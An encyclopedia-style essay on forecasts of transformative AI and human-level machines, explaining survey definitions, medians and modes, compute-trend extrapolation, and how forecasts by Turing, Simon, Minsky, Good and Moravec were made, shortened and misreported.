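# Early forecasts of transformative AI and how public debate came to treat them as settled

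## What a forecast of transformative AI says and how it can be checked

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Since 1950, researchers, company leaders and writers have predicted when it will arrive, or when machines will match people at most kinds of work. These forecasts are called timelines. Some give only a single year. The better ones assign probabilities to many years and define the event precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it has happened.

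The founders of AI research expected human-level machines decades too early, and for a long time the obvious lesson was to discount any near date. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. These recent forecasters underestimated how far AI would get in a year or two, though most of their dates for human-level machines, the kind of forecast the founders got wrong, are still in the future.

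### The event behind the date

Forecasters use several names for the event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote a version of this definition into its charter. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. The best-known survey uses a more demanding definition, under which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Transformative AI is defined by its consequences rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined the term in 2016, and later forecasters have often replaced his definition with a measurable one, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,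 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight such definitions.

They also separate three moments that people often confuse: when a system with the ability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; when businesses use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Decades can pass between these moments. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

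The clearest evidence of how much a forecast date can depend on the definition used comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 774 answered one about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

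(These medians need a gloss. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which need not be the answer of the middle respondent.)

The 69-year gap between the answers is strange because the two questions are so alike. If machines can do every task that workers do, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The automation question followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents of the difficulties. Some respondents may also have pictured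 physical work, or actual adoption, despite the instructions.

The gap between the dates has persisted, whatever its cause. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which respondents gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the newest round, gives dates that are still 56 years apart. AI Impacts surveyed researchers for that round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

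| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The answer format also affects the forecast. In 2023, half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

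The HLMI date came nineteen years closer over eight years of rapid progress, but changing the answer format moves it by seventeen years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by more than fifty. The direction of change is better evidence than any single date because the core wording stayed nearly the same from round to round, although the date for full automation moved later between 2016 and 2022. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the newest round replied, and according to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues it draws from.

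Even specialists sometimes confuse the definitions. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI with an older survey's wording, machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and in one passage they apply that definition to the 2023 results. Those results came from a question about "every task", a much harder standard. A reader of that passage would think the date was for an easier event than the one the respondents were forecasting.

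### Median, mode and scenario

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives the following probabilities for the arrival of AGI. The numbers are invented.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 13% | 21% |
| 2028 | 11% | 32% |
| 2029 | 8% | 40% |
| 2030 | 6% | 46% |
| 2031 | 5% | 51% |
| 2032 | 4% | 55% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 20% (2.5% a year) | 75% |
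| After 2040, or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, is 2031. Both numbers come from the same forecast, and a journalist could truthfully report either one. But someone who hears "2027" will probably not guess that this forecaster sees a 79% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

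If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecast has not failed, but its median moves later. Removing the first two rows leaves 79 points, and their midpoint falls in 2035, four years after the original median. The median moves even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived yet. A headline about an expert pushing back the date could be describing nothing more than this shift.

A scenario forecast is a dated story of one possible future, specific enough to check. Its author has to pick a year for the main event, and the mode, the single most likely year, is a natural choice. But each added detail makes the full story less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. In practice, a scenario's date can also differ from its author's median. Eli Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April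 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Lifland at one point had a median for AGI of about 2031.

A forecast's median date can also depend on a condition in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026 that used an unusually strict definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. But the question asked experts to assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the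 probabilities gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, since the two medians need not come from the same person, but it shows that leaving out the condition makes the median date several years earlier.

### Extending a trend

Many timelines extrapolate a measured trend, which means continuing it beyond the data on the assumption that its causes persist. When a quantity grows by a steady percentage, the most convenient measure of its growth is the doubling time, or how long it takes to double. Forecasters of AI have relied heavily on one such quantity, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At fourfold growth, it doubles every six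 months.

Suppose that some ability requires a thousand times as much training compute as today's models had. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which take five years at one doubling every six months. If the ability really needs eight times more compute than that, the error adds three doublings, or eighteen months. If the doubling time instead lengthens to a year, the original five years become ten. A large error in the estimated requirement can therefore shift the forecast date only slightly, provided that the trend holds and that more compute does produce the ability, neither of which is certain. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and they name things that could end them, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash.

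### Checking a forecast of a single event

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, earned their reputation this way, usually on political and economic questions that resolved soon enough to be scored.

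Transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can collect a hundred cases to check a forecast against. If a forecaster gives it a 70% chance of arriving by some year, either outcome is compatible with that forecast. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Expertise in the technology does not make up for this lack, since experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out about their own respondents.

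A single outcome does give a little evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%. If it arrives by then, the first will have assigned four times as much probability to what happened. If it doesn't, the second will have assigned only slightly more, 95% against 80%. An early date that fails therefore counts only slightly against the forecaster, while one that succeeds looks brilliant. When many people publish early dates, some of them may look brilliant by luck.

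The usual remedy is to score predictions of nearer and smaller events. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment-processing site, and predictions about these can be checked within years. It is less clear how much a good score reveals about the date of AGI, because two people can agree on next year's test results and still disagree by decades about what those results will lead to. When Epoch AI compared people's predictions for 2025 with what happened, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

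### Treating a forecast as settled

People treat a forecast as settled when they use it as a premise for argument or policy without the probability and conditions that its author attached. They can do this even if the forecast turns out to be correct. A reader can look for several signs. People shorten "a 50% chance by 2047" to "by 2047", leave out the conditions, or quote the mode, or the year in a scenario's title, as the date the author expects. The hardest sign to spot is a shift in the burden of proof, where doubters are expected to show why AGI will not come by the date but people who assert the date are not expected to defend it.

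Forecasters are often the first to shorten their own forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the post's full title, they wrote that it looks as if the intelligence explosion, a phase in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will happen in 2027 after all. They left the condition about a slowdown out of the title. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise gives the year 2050 in a heading and the 80% only in the text below. Neither is a misrepresentation, since the missing part is a few lines away, but a reader who repeats only the headline is reporting a different forecast.

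A government can plan for AGI arriving in a given year without treating that date as settled. Defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are, and Sarma and colleagues recommend doing the same for AGI. For example, a government might plan for AGI in 2028 because it considers a 10% chance too large to ignore.

The sociology of expectations studies the effects that promises about a technology have before anyone knows whether they are true. The field owes much to Harro van Lente's work of 1993 and to a 2006 article by Mads Borup and others. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises the Borup group's argument that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. In van Lente's account, a promise that others have accepted becomes a requirement that the people who made it must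 meet.

Barkett applies these ideas to two essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic. Amodei's essay contains far more qualifications than Altman's, but both present AGI as the next step in human history. On Barkett's reading, both essays leave out futures in which AGI comes more slowly or under different control, rather than arguing against them. A close reading of two texts cannot show whether their audiences were convinced.

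## 1950 to 1973: the founders' forecasts and how the press repeated them

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest dated forecasts of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

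No program could do this in open conversation by 2000, but language models could by the mid-2020s. They use far more storage than the billion or so binary digits (about 125 megabytes) Turing thought would be enough. Turing labelled the forecast a conjecture and argued that conjectures do no harm if readers can tell them from proved facts. He also hoped to change minds. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction to the paper by Jack Copeland, regarded the paper as "propaganda" for the view that computers could behave intelligently.

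Even careful readers have shortened Turing's forecast. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes it accurately in the introduction, as a 30% pass rate by 2000, but a few pages later gives it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

The next famous forecasts had much nearer dates. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation were building some of the first programs that solved problems by rules of thumb. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a speech in Pittsburgh that the two had written together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.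 They put no date on that. They did date four smaller predictions, and gave each of them ten years:

- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

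Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their evidence at length. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and their own program could find proofs of theorems in logic. Other computers designed small electric motors, composed counterpoint and played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few", then extrapolated from the speed of research so far.

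The chess prediction came true in 1997, forty years after the speech, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon remarked that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. The other predictions are harder to judge, because nobody had settled which theorems are important or which critics count. But psychologists had plainly not turned most of their theories into programs by 1967. Conversable Economist quotes that fourth prediction only as far as "qualitative statements". Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the rest of the sentence in a chapter for a companion volume on Simon. Without the missing words, the prediction could hardly fail, because psychologists would only have to make qualitative statements.

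Some of their colleagues objected at once. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, sent the journal a sarcastic letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), which advised forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. In their *Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the two summarised Bellman's view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon still defended the forecasts forty years later, when the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. He answered, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), that the four predictions had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. All four included the words "within ten years", so his description is fair only if getting the direction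 right is enough.

Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay in a book, and this moves the apparent deadline from 1980 to 1985. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) shows that the surrounding sentences in the original concern comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work in which machines outperform them by least. If a machine does the work of ten clerks but of only one and a half gardeners, and machines are scarce, it makes sense to put them in the office and leave the garden to people. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of unusual problem solving.

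Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been forecasting anything like high-level machine intelligence, which seems too generous. The passage shows that Simon did not expect mass unemployment, though readers who see only the quotation may well assume he did. But comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything, and Simon introduced the sentence with the word "technologically". His forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980 was therefore as bold as it sounds, and it was wrong.

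Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more guarded at first. In 1961 he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", a claim that the word "may" makes almost impossible to refute. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when no program had anything close to general intelligence.

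### I. J. Good's four dates

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, kept publishing new forecasts. The first is in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the text of a lecture from December 1958. The second is in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), an anthology with "partly-baked ideas" in its subtitle. The third is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. The fourth is in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970).

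| Published | What would arrive | When | Good's qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | If it happens within 100 years, which is "odds on" |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion of science | 1978 | A guess, "for what it is worth" |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the century | "More probable than not" |
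| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 | Give or take ten years |

The first three rows may all express one opinion, even though the date seems to slip steadily. Twenty years from the December 1958 lecture is December 1978, the same year as the 1962 guess. The range in the first forecast runs from about 1972 to the end of 1988, so if Good was right that people would build the machine within a century, they would almost certainly build it before 2000. His forecast therefore implies about the same chance of success by 2000 as within the century. He called the chance within the century "odds on", or better than even, which is also what "more probable than not" means. The events also differ less than their names suggest, since Good thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was nearly good enough to set off the explosion.

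Good's real revision came in 1970, and the passing of time alone does not explain it. If about two-thirds of his probability in 1959 lay inside the stated range and the rest tailed off on either side, the absence of such a machine by 1970 should have moved the midpoint only from late 1978 to late 1979. Good moved it to 1994, evidently because he had come to think the work was harder. His expected wait had grown from twenty years to twenty-four, and his new range ended in 2004.

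Good supported his 1962 guess with an argument from evolution. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but that only about a million of those years were "spent in human form", so most of the difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A much larger brain, at many times the expense, would give the machine the latent intelligence of a baby, and slightly more money would give it that of a baby Newton. People would then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. Muehlhauser quotes Good's cost estimate, which works out at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Evolutionary time is a doubtful measure of engineering difficulty, but Good at least thought the hard part was reproducing abilities that a lizard has, while many of his contemporaries thought it was chess.

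Good described the machine much better than he predicted when it would arrive. In 1965 he expected it to use a very large artificial neural network, work on many things in parallel, handle ordinary language with ease and learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. All of this is true of the leading AI systems of 2026, though he also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. A reader in 1965 who judged the paper by its grasp of the technology would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been misled about the date.

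The same paper contains Good's best-known sentence, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough" to explain how to control it. In his conclusions, some forty pages later, Good repeats the claim about the last invention but leaves out the condition.

### Chess and the first-step fallacy

One reason for the early researchers' optimism was their belief that chess contained the core of intelligence. Monty Newborn, a long-time organiser of computer chess tournaments, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that the first researchers were looking for a problem on which to study how intelligent computers could be, and "somehow, they backed into chess". Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and people regard it as a game for clever players. According to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser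 quotes, the young researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would carry over to everything else that requires intelligence. The belief was flawed, according to the same account, because many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play chess badly.

Simon and Newell were therefore wrong about the kind of machine that would become champion, as well as the date. They expected it to have learned something general about thinking, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips built for chess and could do nothing else. Simon put more weight on its chess knowledge than on its speed. *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) drew attention to the knowledge its builders had added since Kasparov defeated it a year earlier, but that knowledge was also specific to chess. In 1965, Good had already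 worried that a program might win merely by remembering an opening trap, and he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row to prevent this.

Researchers also saw their early programs as the first steps on a continuous path. Simon and Newell's programs proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. This seemed to confirm the ancient view that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence", in the words of the memoir chapter *Allen Newell*, from *This Could Be Important*. Since machines had begun with the highest human faculty, it seemed to follow that the rest would be easy. Even the question of how people think looked like a minor one that psychologists would answer within a few years.

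Critics later called this the first-step fallacy. People see a simple system succeed and assume that more work of the same kind will lead to a practical, intelligent machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared it to climbing a tree to get to the moon. Part of the trouble for the programs of the 1960s was how quickly the number of possibilities grew. If a program tries every sequence of moves and has 30 options at each move, a problem of two moves has 900 sequences, one of four moves has 810,000, and one of ten moves has about 590 trillion. Rules of thumb eliminate many of these, but the number that remain still multiplies with each move. A researcher who watches the program go from two moves to four in a year might expect it to reach ten in another three, but a ten-move problem has hundreds of millions of times as many sequences as a four-move one.

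The perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, is a distant ancestor of the networks in today's language models. But nobody could have worked out from the pace of research in 1958 how long it would take to get from one to the other.

### What the press added

Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built the perceptron, also shows how early a forecast could attract money. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* recalls a 1958 *New York Times* headline about the "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser". Rosenblatt claimed at the time that people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious. In his lecture that December, Good drily listed choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity as the first of Rosenblatt's main contributions so far, and said this had helped to bring in a $100,000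 grant. He added that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

The most notorious forecast appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach had visited the Stanford Research Institute to write about Shakey, a wheeled robot, and also reported a conversation with Minsky. In the article, Minsky predicts that within "three to eight years" there will be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. He predicts that it will reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that colleagues found the timetable a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

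Minsky denied having said it, and the evidence for his denial, which Muehlhauser collected from histories of the field, is fairly strong. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal after the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that nobody had ever demonstrated the robot to Darrach. Yet Darrach described it hurrying from office to office. He also wrote that it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

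Minsky may still have said something of the kind, since people do deny embarrassing remarks. His account of what he had believed instead is also hard to confirm. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could trace that line back only to 1981, and a similar one of McCarthy's only to 1977, by which time the optimism had faded. But the quotation should not count as Minsky's forecast, because Raphael's complaint does not depend on Minsky's memory, and "three to eight years" is far shorter than the generation that Minsky had allowed in print three years before.

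It has circulated as one anyway. Armstrong and colleagues, who set out to assess AI predictions carefully, cite Darrach's article as their example of the claim that AI is "just around the corner". Darrach also reported that many computer scientists considered such talk "cybernetic hoopla", but that remark is much less famous.

Simon's forecasts have changed in the retelling too. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, asks whether Simon was right, "even if his timing was off", that machines will be capable of doing any work a man can do, but leaves out his words "within twenty years" with an ellipsis. Without the deadline, the prediction can still come true. The encyclopedia entry on the chess forecast replaces the world champion with "a grand master", a much easier opponent. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, someone who laughed at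 the forecast because they knew too much about chess to believe it remembers the year as 1956. Some of these changes make Simon look better and some are mistakes, so repetition did not always make the founders sound more extreme.

### The sceptics and the silent majority

At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, challenged the optimists by describing what the programs of the day could not do. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static and almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. He thought it possible but doubtful that, with more memory, the machine could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. (A smartphone of 2015 was about three million times faster than the 704.) Pierce called these "nice bets", but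 asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see the outcome.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop and was more sympathetic to the idea of thinking machines than Pierce. But he told the same panel that computers and brains worked in very different ways. A computer did one small operation at a time and failed if a single connection was wrong, while a brain used many neurons at once and tolerated damage. Recognising patterns and translating languages might therefore need a new type of computer in which, much as in a modern neural network, no single component had an easily described job. Shannon gave no date, but two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, and that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two. He warned in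 the same article that prophets usually underestimate technology because they assume progress is linear when it is exponential.

Dreyfus made the most thorough case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report he wrote for RAND in 1965. He argued that people rely on a mostly unconscious sense of what matters in a situation rather than on explicit rules. A chess master sees at once which few moves deserve attention, and a listener knows from context what an ambiguous sentence means. Dreyfus predicted that programs that manipulated symbols according to rules would soon stall because they lacked this sense. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but came to think that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work "very prescient", but point out that anyone judging by credentials should have trusted the Dartmouth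 group over a philosopher with no standing in the field.

Dreyfus was right about the limits of computers that follow explicit rules, which is a narrower point than some of his admirers and enemies supposed. He often wrote "digital computer" when he meant only that kind. Many of those sentences, read literally, have turned out to be false, because neural networks running on digital computers now recognise faces and follow context. Most AI researchers at the time ignored or misrepresented his argument, and they took some pleasure in his losing a game of chess to an MIT program. The loss did not refute his main claim that success at chess would not lead to general intelligence.

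It is difficult to establish how many researchers agreed with the optimists, because most early papers on AI contain no forecast. Muehlhauser points out that people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The best evidence is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie took in 1972, shortly before governments cut funding for the field. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near machine intelligence, when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives slightly different figures. They are labelled as percentages but add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. On that reading, one respondent expected success within ten years. Darrach's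 "three to eight years" was therefore far from the general opinion two years later.

Michie's poll gives limited support to the view that later writers remembered a few outspoken researchers and took them for the whole field. He took it after several setbacks, so it does not show how the same people would have answered in 1960. In 1966 an official American committee had reported no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and Good had already moved his date. The outspoken researchers Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy also led the field's main laboratories, and McCarthy is said to have founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

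The founders still look overconfident if the *Life* quotation is excluded. Simon's forecast of twenty years, Minsky's of a generation and Good's of 1978 all appeared in their own published words, and all were too early. The quieter majority was not especially accurate either. About 59% of Michie's respondents expected human-level machines by 2022, but by most definitions none existed by the end of that year.

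## 1973 to 2010: forecasts from the growth of computer power

AI researchers lost some of their funding after failing to keep the promises they made in the 1960s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote in an official review of British AI research that the field had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives" and that many of its methods would fail on real-world problems. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. At about the same time, DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI grants, which the field's leaders had been allowed to spend almost as they liked.

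People now call a slump of this kind an AI winter. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the 1970s had one, because membership in the AI group of the main American computing society almost tripled between 1973 and 1978. But according to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. Hans Moravec, who was then building a robot that could see at Stanford, blamed grant proposals for the trouble. He said researchers felt they could not promise less than they had last time, so they promised more.

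Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Older researchers grew uneasy, and at a 1984 panel discussion the moderator, Drew McDermott, said that expectations might be too high and urged colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". AI researchers coined the term near the height of the boom to warn against their own field's promises. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Companies also gave up many expert systems, which were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual cases.

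The promises of the 1980s were mostly about useful products, so few of them gave dates for human-level AI. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual dates published from 1971 to 1992. Moravec published two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz the third, and both based their dates on the growth of computer power.

### From the retina to a date

A forecaster using this method estimates how many operations a second a computer would need to do the work of a brain, measures how quickly the computing power that a fixed sum buys is growing, and calculates when that sum will buy enough. If the power it buys now is too low by a factor of G and doubles every T years, the wait is T × log₂G years. If it is too low by a factor of a million, the wait is about twenty doublings, or thirty years if each doubling takes eighteen months.

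Moravec came to this idea through frustration with robot vision. Stanford's computer, which ran about a million instructions a second, needed hours to match the views from two cameras. Moravec thought existing computers were far too slow for full intelligence, while his adviser, John McCarthy, held that they were fast enough and lacked only the right programs. In 1974 Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). Four years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he argued that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years. This would have required wiring together about a million of the new microprocessors at a cost of billions of dollars, and nobody offered to fund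 it.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A program needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. He then extended the historical fall in the cost of computing and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These dates imply that the price of computing would fall ten-thousandfold in twenty years, halving every eighteen months.

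Moravec gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer powerful enough for human-level AI, but he doubted that anyone would tie up such an expensive machine to imitate one person. He expected humanlike performance in about forty years, when the hardware became cheap. Later writers have sometimes mistakenly given 2010 as his date for human-level AI itself.

Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the eye. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so his estimate rose tenfold, to 100 trillion instructions a second. He still expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed before 2030, because computers had been improving faster than he had assumed. By his account, their power had doubled every two years after the Second World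 War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s.

Moravec's date for humanlike machines slipped. In 1988 he had placed humanlike competence forty years away, and he gave the same interval a decade later in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998). He expected four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and then a person. He admitted that the schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", and joked that a book in 2008 would correct it.

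Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was uncertain. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. If he had scaled by neurons with those figures, he would have got one trillion instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate. He used chess as a check. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips were equivalent to a general computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two numbers agree if Kasparov's brain is one-thirtieth as efficient at chess as it is at the things brains evolved to do. Moravec called this plausible, but he had no separate measurement of that ratio, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

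### What a thousandfold error does to the date

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who became the method's best-known advocate, used a much higher figure for the brain, 20,000 trillion calculations a second, according to the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019). As with training compute, disagreements about this figure matter little if the trend holds. The table below starts from Moravec's statement that $1,000 bought a million instructions a second in 1990, and gives the year when $1,000 would buy computing power equivalent to a brain's.

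| Operations a second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion (Moravec, 1988) | 2013 | 2025 | 2037 |
| 100 trillion (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 20,000 trillion (Kurzweil) | 2024 | 2041 | 2058 |
| 100,000 trillion (a thousand times Moravec's 1998 figure) | 2027 | 2045 | 2063 |

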